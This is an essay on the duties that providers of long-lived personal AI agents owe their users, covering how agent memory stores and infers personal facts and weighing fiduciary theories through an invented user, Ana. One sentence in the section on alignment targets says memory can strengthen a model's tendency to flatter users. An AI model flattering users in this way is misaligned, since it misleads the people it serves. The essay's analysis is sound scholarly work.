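# What a Long-Lived Personal AI Agent Owes the Person It Has Learned About

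## What is a long-lived personal agent, and what does it learn about its user?

A long-lived personal agent is an AI system that acts for one person over months or years and keeps a memory of that person. It may read the person's mail, plan trips, draft letters and answer questions, using information from earlier tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer assistants with such a memory, and open-source software lets people run one on their own computer. An agent that handles a person's letters to their doctor and their divorce lawyer has information about both their health and their divorce, while the doctor and lawyer may each have only part of it. After a few years, the agent may hold more information about its user than any doctor, lawyer or friend does. Doctors and lawyers owe duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality to the people who confide in them. Nobody has settled whether an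 AI agent, or the company behind it, owes its user comparable duties.

An agent differs from an ordinary chatbot in what it does and what it remembers. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes a chatbot as returning text and waiting for the next prompt, while an agent works through many steps towards a goal and operates other software. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) compared chatbots without memory to brilliant interns who forget everything after the meeting. In practice the distinction has become less clear, because ChatGPT and Claude began as chatbots without memory and have since gained both memory and the ability to act.

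### How the memory works

A language model keeps no record of past conversations. It answers from its training and from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time, and each new session starts with that window empty. *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026) defines agent memory as storage that carries facts, preferences and past actions across sessions. This storage is outside the model, in a database or a set of files. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing memory systems, reduces their workings to four operations: retain, recall, delete and consolidate.

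The first step in retaining information is extraction, in which a language model picks out what seems worth keeping, either during a conversation or after it. ChatGPT's first memory, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*. Claude doesn't need such cues. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and Claude uses the new date from the start of the next conversation.

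Agents often store their memory as plain text. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run themselves, writes its memory to files that the user can open in any editor. USER.md is for stable preferences and relationships, MEMORY.md is for lasting facts and decisions, and dated notes are for each day's events.

Facts become outdated, so the system also has to revise them. OpenAI uses the name "dreaming" for a background process that reviews many past conversations and rewrites ChatGPT's memory. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenClaw uses the same word for a process that condenses the daily notes into MEMORY.md. The user takes no part in this rewriting, and after enough rounds the memory may contain few of the user's own words.

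Finally the stored text has to get back in front of the model. If the store is small, the software can simply paste in all of it:

prompt = memory store + new request

An agent with a large store has to select, so its prompt contains only the entries that look relevant. Gemini works this way, as Android Authority reported when Google connected it to users' mail and photos. OpenClaw loads its two long-term files at the start of a session but searches the older daily notes when they seem useful. Designs also differ in what triggers the search. Goel and colleagues describe one in which the model decides when to look something up, and another in which the surrounding software fetches memories before every turn and stores the exchange afterwards.

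In OpenAI's example of the effect of memory, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. With memory, the prompt contains extra text about the user, which lets ChatGPT name their Sony camera, the housing and both kinds of flash, and recommend a trigger that fits one of them.

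A stored fact may therefore play no part in an answer. The search may miss it, or the file may have outgrown its allotted space, in which case OpenClaw keeps the full version on disk and passes the model a truncated copy. A stored fact can also turn up where the user would not want it, which is one of the failures that Goel and colleagues test for. The memory system is mechanically a text file and a search function, but they call it the "custodian" of its user's information, a word with some legal weight.

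### What the user said, what the accounts reveal, what the agent infers

Users tell an agent some things outright, and could have chosen not to. Sometimes they do this deliberately, by filling in standing instructions or asking the agent to remember a nut allergy, but mostly they mention things in passing while asking for something else.

Connected accounts remove much of that chance. In the launch post *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google vice-president Woodward (2026) describes standing in line at a tyre shop without the minivan's licence plate number. Gemini helped by using information that nobody had typed into a chat. It read the number off a picture in Google Photos, identified the van's exact version from Gmail, and suggested all-weather tyres, mentioning the family's road trips to Oklahoma.

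Users had to turn on face grouping, mark which face was theirs, and let Google estimate missing photo locations before Gemini could draw on Google Photos in this way. In return, Google promised "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world".

An agent also infers things that don't appear in any message or account. Some of these inferences are wrong. Woodward warns that hundreds of photos at a golf course may lead Gemini to conclude that the user loves golf, when the user is there out of love for a son who plays. The same post says Gemini may struggle with changes in relationships, such as divorces. Correct inferences can be worse. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent with access to many parts of a life can piece together an illness, cognitive decline, financial distress or immigration status from data it gathered for unrelated tasks. Providers openly acknowledge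 at least some mild inferences. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* tells business customers that Gemini Enterprise infers their location and stylistic preferences.

Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, goes further and argues that a memory log as a whole holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". That seems too strong for a sibling's name or a licence plate, but it is about right for inferences, which are also the hardest part of the store for a user to check. A user can compare a stated fact with their own recollection and can look through the mailbox, but a model can draw an inference while answering and never record it. Rules about storage therefore limit only part of what an agent can know. Even if a provider forbids its agent to save anyone's immigration status, an agent that reads the mail can still work it out again from a letter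 about a visa appointment.

### The main assistants in late 2026

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. OpenAI says it built the current version for hundreds of millions of users and for spans of several years.

Claude's memory is on by default for personal plans, including free ones, and it covers "the people and places in your work and life". Ordinary chat shares this memory with Cowork, where users hand over whole tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude does not store information about health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity unless the user switches that on, and a notice then appears each time it saves such information. Claude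 does not store government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even if the user asks.

Google's Personal Intelligence feature connects Gemini to the user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and it is off until the user turns it on. Google announced Gemini Spark, an agent that keeps working after the user closes their laptop, in *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026). Spark can search card statements for forgotten subscriptions, or watch an inbox for school deadlines and send both parents a digest. It can use websites where the user is signed in, and it shares names, contact details, files and preferences with third parties when a task requires it. It is designed to ask before it sends messages, spends money or submits forms. Even so, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*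 advises users to avoid tasks that involve information they find sensitive, which is hard to do when Spark reads their email.

Other companies are moving the same way. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe how Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which dates from May 2026, combines a customer's full shopping history with preferences and audio data. Goel and colleagues count Grok Bot and Meta's Muse among the commercial agents that persist between sessions. Apple may follow. *Apple Developing Siri AI 'Memory Graph' for Personal Context* (Levytam, 2026) reports code for an unfinished Siri memory that covers relationships, routines and health. Siegler (2026) argues in *The AI Assistant Wars* that these assistants have a better chance than their predecessors because they are proactive, so the user no longer has to start every conversation. A proactive agent also has to decide which memories to bring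 up.

People who distrust all of these companies can host an agent themselves. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are the best-known open-source choices. According to OpenClaw's documentation, there is "no hidden state", meaning the model remembers only what the software has saved to disk. The user owns the files and can delete them. But if the agent uses a commercial model, that model's provider still receives each prompt, including any memories the software has added.

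In hosted products, seeing and deleting memories is harder than the settings menus suggest. ChatGPT shows a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may leave things out. Clicking "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up a subject less often but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it. To remove a fact, a user must delete the memory, the chat and any copy in files or connected apps, and OpenAI may still keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Claude lists its memories by topic and lets users edit or delete each one, but deleting a conversation leaves the memories that came from it in place. To remove a fact that Gemini got from a connected app, Google's instructions are to delete the chats and disconnect the app, because Gemini can still retrieve the fact if the user does only one. Google has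 since added a summary page to Gemini, and Schwartz (2026), in *I looked at Gemini's new Memory summary*, was surprised by how much the assistant remembered.

Users can also move what an agent has learned about them over several years to another company's agent within a minute. Google's *Make the switch* gives them a prompt to paste into their old assistant, which then writes a summary of their preferences and relationships for Gemini to import.

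### The parties and the terms

The user is the person the agent serves. The provider is the company, or companies, in control of the agent. Sometimes one company trains the model and another builds the service on top of it, and where that matters, the first is called the developer and the second the deployer. Other people in the user's life also appear in the store, usually without having agreed to anything, because they wrote an email, were in a photograph or came up in a complaint.

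In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control, and owes the principal duties. A software agent is a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal. It cannot simply take on the legal role because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, the law treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, and an AI agent has neither legal personhood nor assets to pay damages. Any legal duty must therefore fall on a person or company, even if the software carries it out.

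The general legal term for a person under such duties is "fiduciary", meaning someone entrusted with discretion over another person's interests and bound to use it for that person. The duty of loyalty forbids putting one's own interests, or a third party's, before the user's. The duty of care requires acting competently, including making the effort to find out what that involves. The duty of confidentiality forbids disclosing or exploiting what one learned in the relationship.

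In AI research, an alignment target is what an AI system is meant to serve, which might be the user's instructions, present preferences, considered values or long-term interests. These seldom conflict over a single evening, but they can diverge over several years, and a memory of what the user used to want makes the difference visible. Memory can also strengthen a model's tendency to flatter, since it gives the model more of the user's opinions to agree with.

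### Ana

Ana is an invented user who has had the same agent for six years. No ChatGPT customer could have used the product's memory for that long yet, because it dates only from 2024, but the case otherwise requires no new technology.

The agent knows that Ana takes antidepressants, because she asked it about side effects and later allowed it to store health information so that she wouldn't have to keep explaining. It knows her unfinished novel, which she has been pasting in chapter by chapter and has shown to nobody else. It found out about her debt, which she never mentioned, from the card statements in her mailbox. It learned from her messages to recruiters that she is looking for a job, which her employer doesn't know. It inferred her separation from a change in her calendar and a search for one-bedroom flats, some weeks before she mentioned it.

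The agent has also learned from Ana's late-night questions and the clinic's emails that Ana's mother has dementia. Her mother has never used the agent and has no settings page where she can see or delete what it holds about her.

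## Why would knowing someone create duties, and who bears them?

Suppose a stalker, a data broker and a doctor all know that Ana takes antidepressants. The stalker found an empty packet in her bin. The broker, a company that trades in personal records, worked it out from her purchases. Ana told the doctor at an appointment.

Any of them could use that fact to hurt Ana, and none of them should. Only the doctor also has a duty to use it for her benefit, such as by checking it before prescribing another drug. The stalker has no duty to warn her about drug interactions. Since they all know the same thing, knowledge alone can't explain the doctor's extra duties. Those must come from how the doctor learned the fact or from what the doctor may do with it, and there are at least five theories about which. Ana's agent also knows about the antidepressants, but none of the theories fits it perfectly.

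### Vulnerability and power

The widest theory bases special duties on vulnerability. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin argued that people owe special duties well beyond their promises and contracts. The online essay *The Vulnerability Principle* gives his rule that we have special responsibilities to protect other people "to the extent that those others are specially vulnerable" to our choices or dependent on them. Voluntarists disagree. They think people have special responsibilities only if they have taken them on. According to *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same blog, Goodin applied his principle even to promises and contracts, where voluntarism looks most natural. *Professional Responsibilities* explains that he also thought what a doctor or lawyer owes a client depends on how vulnerable the client is to their choices.

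Ana is exposed to her agent's choices. It drafts her messages, and she could lose her job over one careless line about recruiters. Goodin's theory is also the only one of the five that offers her mother much protection. Her mother never dealt with the agent or its provider, but a leak about her dementia could still hurt her.

The stalker is a problem for Goodin's principle. Ana is probably more vulnerable to him than to her doctor, so the principle would give him the heavier responsibility to protect her. He would have some responsibility, since he would have to call an ambulance if she collapsed in the street and only he was watching. But any passer-by would have the same duty, and it is much narrower than a duty to look after someone's affairs on their behalf. Vulnerability explains how much harm a betrayal could do, but it doesn't identify the people Ana has trusted. The Supreme Court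 of Canada made a similar point about the law in *Galambos v Perez* (2009), saying that protecting the vulnerable was too broad a description of fiduciary law's purpose.

In that case, Perez worked for Galambos's law firm and had advanced it cash. The court held that Galambos owed her no fiduciary duty over the advances, because he had no discretionary power over her interests. *A Theory of Fiduciary Liability* (Miller, 2011) builds on this reasoning to give a general definition of a fiduciary relationship as one in which one party has discretionary power over the significant practical interests of another.

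Miller argues that the power that makes someone a fiduciary is authority to act on another person's interests, not just access to those interests or influence over them. People can get access or influence by luck, but someone has to grant or accept authority. Authority also permits acts that would otherwise be wrong, as when a patient's consent allows a surgeon to operate. The stalker and the broker have access to Ana's secret and could use it to influence her life, but only the doctor has authority to act on any of her interests.

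Ana's agent seems to be in the doctor's position rather than the stalker's. The stalker would wrong her by reading her mail, but the agent has her permission when it reads the same mail to find a card statement. It also has discretion over which messages to open and what to do about them. Miller counts a person's health and personal integrity among the interests that fiduciary power can affect, along with property and legal rights. Australian courts have confined fiduciary claims to economic interests, so there Ana's debt might qualify but her antidepressants would not. Miller calls that limit arbitrary, and it's hard to see why an agent that handles both should owe her fiduciary duties only about the debt.

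The theory fits an agent that acts for someone better than it fits one that only talks. When Ana first asked about side effects, the answer may have influenced her, but she hadn't yet let the agent do anything on her behalf. On Miller's account, the duties would begin when she let the agent use her mailbox or calendar, or perhaps when she let the provider keep and rewrite a record of her life in the memory store.

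The duties also end where the authority ends. Galambos's firm had once done legal work for Perez, but the court found that this work did not cover her later decision to advance the firm money. Ana gave the agent access to her calendar to arrange meetings, and nobody gave it authority over her marriage. But the duty should still cover the separation it inferred, because the inference came from access that she granted for a purpose. Similarly, a doctor who notices a bruise while examining a patient for a cough can't gossip about it.

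### Undertakings, friends and contracts

Perez's lawyers had argued that her reasonable expectations were enough to make Galambos a fiduciary. The court rejected this because it would let one person impose heavy duties on another just by trusting them. It required an undertaking, which is a stated or implied commitment to act in the other person's interests. To find an implied one, judges can look at professional norms, common practice, and whether the supposed fiduciary induced the other person to rely on their loyalty. By this test, Ana's trust, even after six years, would not bind a provider that had done nothing to invite it.

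Edelman (2013), then a judge in Western Australia, argues in *The Role of Status in the Law of Obligations* that even a solicitor's fiduciary duties come from what the solicitor undertook, and that the job title is only evidence of that undertaking. The test is what a reasonable person would understand from the fiduciary's conduct, not what the fiduciary privately intended. Because a duty to be loyal "invites the question: loyalty to do what?", a court first has to establish what the fiduciary undertook.

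One of his examples applies well to AI agents. A financial firm owes fiduciary duties once it stops being a "mere salesman" and starts advising the client. An agent that shows Ana a page of flats for rent is acting much like a salesman. If she asks it to find the best flat she can afford, and it reads her card statements to work out her budget, it is doing an adviser's job.

Lawyers dispute whether every fiduciary duty needs an undertaking. Conaglen (2013), in *Fiduciary duties and voluntary undertakings*, rejects Edelman's thesis that it does and argues that another account explains the case law better. English courts accept that fiduciary duties can arise outside the familiar relationships without an explicit undertaking, although Conventus Law reports that a judge called such cases "exceptional". These cases are less of a problem for Edelman because he also finds undertakings in conduct.

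Many users would compare their agent to a friend. Leib, in *Friends as Fiduciaries* (2009), argues that close friends resemble fiduciaries because they trust each other, have easy access to each other's secrets, and can't practically check up on each other. He imagines two friends, John and David, who talk for years about starting an environmentally friendly drinks company in China. While John is away on research, David takes the idea to an acquaintance, who sets up the company and gives David a million-dollar consulting contract. John has no contract to sue on, but Leib thinks a court could still find that David breached a fiduciary duty, and could consider making him share or hand over the gain.

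Ana's novel is in a similar position to John's idea. She has shown it only to the agent, made no special agreement about it, and would struggle to find out if someone at the provider passed the plot to a film studio. Leib's reasons for worrying about David apply more strongly to the provider, because John could at least ring David and ask.

Unlike a friend, the agent has no debts or dying marriage of its own to confide in return. Leib considers whether fiduciary duties are a poor fit for friends because friends are equals. The inequality here helps his argument, since doctors owe fiduciary duties to patients and don't usually confide in them either. Posner raises a different objection in *Huck and Jim and Law*, a review of Leib's later book, where he writes that anyone who wants the law to regulate friendship doesn't understand friendship. Even if Posner is right, his objection gives a company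 no defence. Legal duties might spoil a friendship by making it formal, but Ana's relationship with the provider was already formal because it began with terms of service.

Easterbrook and Fischel (1993), the best-known contractarians about fiduciary duty, would find this moral reasoning unnecessary. Sitkoff (2024) explains that contractarians take the fiduciary relationship to rest on voluntary agreement, without claiming that fiduciary law is just ordinary contract law. On their view, no contract can cover everything an adviser or trustee might do, so courts fill the gaps with the terms the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them. *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* argues that fiduciary duties are these default terms and have "no moral footing".

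This theory fits Ana's case surprisingly well. When she signed up, she could not have listed everything the agent would learn, so her contract inevitably had gaps. If she had bargained, she would surely have asked the provider not to sell news of her job search to her employer, and a provider that wanted her business would have agreed. The theory is less good at explaining how courts respond to betrayal. Leib points out that judges condemn disloyal fiduciaries in moral language they rarely use for a broken contract, and that they often award more than the victim lost. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without the prior review his contract required. The book revealed no confidential information, but the US Supreme Court upheld an order taking his gains from it. If the provider made money from Ana's novel without reducing her sales, a similar remedy would still take the profit.

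Of the five theories, Miller's authority and Edelman's undertaking best separate the doctor from the stalker and the broker. Only the doctor offered to act for Ana, and only the doctor had her permission. Knowledge by itself creates a duty not to misuse it, which binds the stalker too. Knowledge gained through invited trust creates a further duty to use it for her. That knowledge also makes the further duty more demanding, because an adviser who knows about her debt can do more harm, and more good, than one who doesn't. The agent's knowledge of the debt is of this kind, because it came from a mailbox she had opened to the agent for her own purposes.

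### Who is bound when the agent is software?

Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* quotes the traditional American definition of agency, under which the principal and the agent must both consent to the relationship. Software can't give legal consent, so Consumer Reports uses the term "agentic system" for the software together with the organisation that runs it, and relies on the organisation to make the legal commitment.

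The law could instead make the software a legal person. Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers that have legal personality. In each case human officeholders act for the legal person, and a court can find, question and replace them. Rajagopalan concludes that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling AI agents. Making the software a legal person would not help Ana if it had no money and no officers.

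*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) offers a way to hold somebody responsible without deciding what the software is. Many legal rules depend on what a person intended, and AI programs, at least those of 2024, don't have intentions in the way that humans do. If liability depended on the program's intention, companies could escape it by using a program to do the work.

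The proposed remedy is objective standards, which courts already apply to people whose minds they can't read. A court can presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can ignore intention and compare the conduct with what a careful person would have done. In either case, the responsibility falls on the people and companies behind the program. They may have used it to act on their behalf, trained or supervised it badly, or hosted it for others when they should have foreseen harm.

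Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI. A company that uses software to do a fiduciary's work must therefore meet a fiduciary's standard. If a human assistant would have to keep Ana's separation private, the provider has the same duty when a language model does the assistant's work.

Ana has responsibilities under this scheme too. If her agent signs a lease for her, she is answerable to the landlord as the agent's principal, and not knowing what it was doing is no excuse. The provider may owe Ana a fiduciary's care.

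Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also think the law can do without AI personhood, but they are more willing to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents kept to goals and formed their own strategies. This disagreement matters less than it might in Ana's case, because a fiduciary standard is objective and she wouldn't need to prove that any person or machine meant to betray her.

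Ayres and Balkin don't say when a program's work counts as fiduciary. They develop their examples for defamation and copyright, where the victim is usually a stranger to the company, and mention fiduciary work only briefly. Marks makes the same criticism in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026). Balkin had earlier proposed treating digital companies as "information fiduciaries" because of the data they collect, but that proposal was about companies in general and doesn't explain what makes an agent like Ana's different.

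### Lange's argument

The most developed answer for AI assistants is *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026), by a philosopher at LMU Munich. Lange observes that work on how an assistant should treat its user usually considers only the two of them, but a third party always decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Lange calls this party the developer but means whoever exercises that control, that is, the provider. The relationship is therefore a triad of user, AI and provider, and the provider can make choices that wrong the user even while the assistant gives good answers.

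The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider has continuing discretion over interests central to the user's welfare, among them mental health, decision-making, time and attention.
2. Users can't protect themselves against the provider's choices. They have no access to the training data or to plans for revising the system, and can't verify that it works in their interests.
3. Over time users come to rely on the provider, because they have put information, settings and sometimes feelings into the system.
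4. By designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user, the provider undertakes to act for the user, who reasonably relies on this.
5. A party with this kind of discretion that has given this kind of undertaking is a fiduciary.

Lange accepts that control alone doesn't make someone a fiduciary, since employers have discretionary control over important interests of their employees without being their fiduciaries. His argument therefore depends on step 4. On his account, an AI provider becomes a fiduciary because of the facts of the relationship, as a family friend might by taking over an old man's finances, and not because it belongs to an established category such as trustee.

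Lange's claim that design amounts to an undertaking relies heavily on the assistant's attentiveness, constancy and apparent concern for the user. Manner alone looks like weak evidence, since a greetings card can express concern without committing the printer to anything. The evidence is much better when the provider invites the user to hand over tasks and connect accounts so that its agent can act for them. Ana's agent asked for access to her mailbox in order to deal with her mail, and a reasonable person would take that as an offer to deal with it on her behalf, whatever the agent's manner. For agents that act, then, the argument can be based on delegation and depend little on manner. It is weaker for an assistant that only talks, unless its provider sells it as an adviser or companion.

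According to Lange, fiduciary status is all-or-nothing. Once a provider has given the undertaking, all the duties apply. How much the provider must do to meet them depends on what the system is for, how much disclosure and personalisation it invites, and how long a relationship it is designed for. The provider of a companion app, for example, must do more than the provider of a productivity tool. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets all three conditions if someone uses it for months, gives it custom instructions and trusts it with personal context.

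He is less clear about when a provider becomes a fiduciary. If the test is what the provider designed, Ana's provider was a fiduciary from the first day, because it built the agent's memory to last. If the test is reliance, it may have become one gradually during the first year, on no particular date. The first reading seems better because it lets the provider know its position in advance and stops it from arguing that Ana simply told it too much. On that reading, Ana's six years of disclosures increase what the duties require, but the duties existed from the start.

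Lange lists four duties for the provider: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty still allows the provider to make a profit. Good faith requires it to use its authority only for purposes that fit the relationship and the user's reasonable expectations. Candour requires it to tell users the material facts they need to protect themselves, both at the start and when something important changes.

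Lange's list of four duties omits confidentiality, which is odd for a relationship built on disclosure. Marks includes it, alongside loyalty and care. Lange's duties would cover some breaches of confidentiality. Selling Ana's diagnosis would be disloyal, and using her novel for an unrelated project would breach good faith. But the agent could also reveal a secret without any conflict of interest or hidden purpose, for example by mentioning her separation in a cheerful message to her aunt. Lange says that the duties could be divided differently and that the choice matters little, so adding a fifth shouldn't be a problem for his theory.

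### Objections to binding the provider

**Users know it is a product.** Ana knows that a company sells the agent and that it isn't her friend. Lange argues that buying it still creates more than a customer's rights, because the user gets continuing support from a provider that keeps control of the agent, whereas an ordinary sale is an exchange for a finished thing. Ana also knows that her doctor is paid, and her knowing this doesn't release the doctor from working in her interest.

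The objection does have some force against claims about what the duties require. Marks notes that users may reasonably expect something different from a "doctor bot" than from a doctor. Ana can't demand a psychiatrist's judgment from a general assistant that never claimed to have it. But she can still expect its provider not to use her prescription against her, because that duty doesn't depend on medical training.

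**The terms of service disclaim the role.** A provider could write that it is nobody's fiduciary and have every user click "accept". Lange replies that fiduciary law typically treats an undertaking made by conduct as binding even if the contract disavows it, and Marks argues that companies shouldn't be able to escape these duties with boilerplate. But the law is less settled than Lange's reply suggests. Edelman says a trustee's terms can permit profits from the position or exclude fiduciary duties altogether. He quotes an influential Australian judgment that a fiduciary relationship has to conform to the contract and can't change its effect. Contractarians also have to take disclaimers seriously, since a default term gives way when the parties agree otherwise. They might doubt, though, that Ana agreed to anything by clicking.

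Under Miller's theory, the provider has less room to disclaim its duties. The judgment in *Galambos* doesn't make clear whether a fiduciary must accept the duties or only the power. Miller thinks parts of the judgment suggest that it must accept the duties, but he believes accepting the power is enough. A provider could not keep reading Ana's mail for her and refuse the responsibility, but it could avoid the duties by giving up the power, for example by offering an agent that can't open mail. Miller's is the better moral view, because the provider gets the access only by offering to help. In a court that follows Edelman, though, a clearly written disclaimer might well succeed, and users would need legislation to override it. Edelman accepts that a parliament can create such duties.

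**Several companies share control.** One company may train the model, a second adapt it and a third sell the agent to Ana. Lange assigns duties according to control. Whoever sets the training objectives owes loyalty in setting them, whoever controls monitoring and revisions owes care and good faith, and companies that share control share the duties. Ayres and Balkin similarly divide responsibility along the production chain, according to each company's part in making the product.

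This creates a problem for Lange, who said that control without an undertaking makes nobody a fiduciary. A developer that sells model access to other businesses may never have communicated with Ana, so it is hard to see what it undertook to do for her. Marks places the fiduciary duties on the deployer, the company that offers the system to the user, and that seems right when the developer stays in the background. The deployer would then have to choose its model carefully and answer to Ana for the choice. The developer would still owe the ordinary duties of a manufacturer, including the reasonable care in design and training that Ayres and Balkin describe. If it advertises the agent to the public under its own name, or keeps users' memories on its own servers, its position becomes more like the deployer's. The question doesn't arise when one company is both developer and deployer, as with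 the main commercial assistants.

**A self-hosted agent has no company to bear the duty.** Lange's argument leaves out models that people run on their own computers. If Ana ran OpenClaw on her laptop with a local model, no company would hold her memory store or decide what happened to it. She would be both user and operator, and she can't be her own fiduciary. This differs from Rajagopalan's worry about agents with no identifiable human behind them, because Ana is identifiable but is also the person who needs protecting.

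Some duties remain when an agent is self-hosted. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the programmers who wrote the software could still be liable for a dangerous design. If Ana connects the agent to a commercial model, the company behind that model should keep her prompts confidential. If her brother runs the agent for her on a machine in his house, he can read the file about her debt and change what the agent does. He offered to look after it and she accepted, so he is a better candidate for a fiduciary than the volunteers whose code he downloaded. If Ana runs everything herself with a local model, she has more control but fewer people to hold to account. That may be a fair exchange for someone who can read the configuration files, but it is a poor one for a user who chose self-hosting because a friend said it was private.

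### What the agent itself can owe

People will keep saying that the agent owes Ana confidentiality, and this can be true even if the software is not a legal or moral person. The statement sets a standard for the agent's conduct. An agent that meets the standard doesn't tell her employer about the recruiters, whatever is going on inside it. Engineers can train an agent to meet the standard and test whether it does, and a court can compare what the agent did with what a loyal human assistant would have done. *Law-Following AI* (2025) treats law similarly when it proposes designing AI agents to obey rules made for humans.

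Ana can lose her job if the agent sends the wrong email, and the standard exists to prevent that, even if the agent only imitates loyalty. If loyalty requires caring about a person, the agent may never be loyal. *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out* (Galoob and Leib, 2018) describes the fiduciary relationship as organised around trust and betrayal, and it's doubtful that a text file and a language model can betray anyone.

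The standard for the agent doesn't replace the provider's duties, and an agent can meet it while its provider is in breach. In Lange's account, loyalty governs the conditions under which the provider exercises its control, not how the system behaves, so better answers can leave a conflict of interest in place. Ana's agent might give her excellent advice about her debt while the provider designed its next update to keep indebted users talking. Conversely, a careful provider may ship an agent that reveals a secret because of a fault nobody could reasonably have found. The agent would have fallen short of the standard, but whether the provider had also breached a duty would depend on how it built, tested and supervised the agent.

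## Should companies that hold personal knowledge be treated as fiduciaries?

Legal scholars were debating this question long before anyone had an AI agent. Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, suggested in 2001 that some internet companies already had a fiduciary relationship with their users. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, made a similar case in 2004, as he recounts on TeachPrivacy. Ten years later, Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed the version that won over senators. He wanted to protect privacy online without violating the US constitutional right to free speech.

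### Balkin's analogy with doctors and lawyers

Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, considers fiduciaries who look after information instead of money or property. The law already requires doctors, lawyers and accountants to use a client's secrets for the client's benefit and bars them from revealing those secrets to the client's disadvantage. The client can sue if they do. Balkin calls these professionals information fiduciaries. His definition, quoted in Haupt's *Platforms as Trustees* (2020), covers any person or business that has "taken on special duties with respect to the information" it obtains through a relationship.

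Balkin argues that many online companies are in a similar position, since people have to trust them with sensitive information to use their services. If the law treats such a company as a stranger, the company owes its users only what it promises in its terms of service, which it can often rewrite by giving notice. An information fiduciary may not use the information against its users, even if it never promised not to. As a fiduciary, Ana's provider would have to keep her job search from her employer whether or not its terms mentioned job searches.

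In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin lists three duties: confidentiality, care and loyalty. He adds that they must "run with the data", so a company that shares a user's information has to make sure the recipient is equally trustworthy and has the same legal duties. If Ana's provider sent her novel to a storage contractor, the contractor would owe her the same duties as the provider. Older law sometimes makes third parties liable too. Solove cites a 1965 case, *Hammonds v. Aetna*, in which a court held an insurance company liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidence.

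The 2020 essay also extends the duties to anyone whose data a company collects in the course of its business. That would include Ana's mother, which is welcome but hard to reconcile with Balkin's definition, because he derives the duties from a relationship and she has none with the provider.

Balkin would adjust a company's fiduciary duties to the service it provides and the kind of dependence it encourages. He never claimed that Google owes its users everything a psychotherapist owes a patient. Under his approach, having a search box on its website would not by itself make a company a fiduciary, and a small company could qualify while a large one did not.

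### Why free speech matters to the argument

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, and a company can argue that passing on facts about its users is speech. Balkin replies that the law already forbids doctors to reveal a patient's diagnosis because of their relationship with the patient, although a stranger who learned the same fact might have a right to repeat it. If online companies have a similar relationship with their users, the government should have more room to restrict what they do with users' information. The medical and legal professions are older than the amendment, but Balkin thinks this doesn't matter because the law has recognised other fiduciaries since.

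Balkin applies the same reasoning to government searches. Under a doctrine associated with *Smith v. Maryland*, Americans lose much of their constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. Balkin would make an exception for information fiduciaries, so the government would need a warrant to get the information they hold.

David Pozen of Columbia Law School, one of Balkin's main critics, thinks the free-speech benefit is a fantasy. In an interview with Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that the Supreme Court had recently refused to treat professional speech differently from other speech, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*. He added that even the cases most helpful to Balkin emphasise a close personal relationship, which Facebook doesn't have with its billions of users. This second objection applies less to Ana's agent, which has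 handled her letters for six years, though a court might still say that she is close to the software and not to the company. Balkin's constitutional argument is therefore easier to make for an agent provider than for Facebook, but it could still fail.

### A bargain or a binding duty?

Balkin expected legislators to find it hard to define which companies should qualify. He took up a suggestion from Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School to reward companies that volunteer, perhaps with tax incentives or legal immunities. In 2016 the two proposed a "grand bargain" in *The Atlantic*. As Pozen describes it, a federal law would let a company choose to become an information fiduciary and promise not to use personal data to discriminate unfairly or abuse its users' trust. In return, the law would override many state and local privacy laws.

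In *Mark Zuckerberg Can Still Fix This Mess*, Zittrain accepted that serving users' interests might reduce Facebook's growth or profits, but said this was no good reason to continue doing harm. He still wanted the law to nudge companies without requiring anything outright. But a company planning to exploit its users can decline to join a voluntary scheme.

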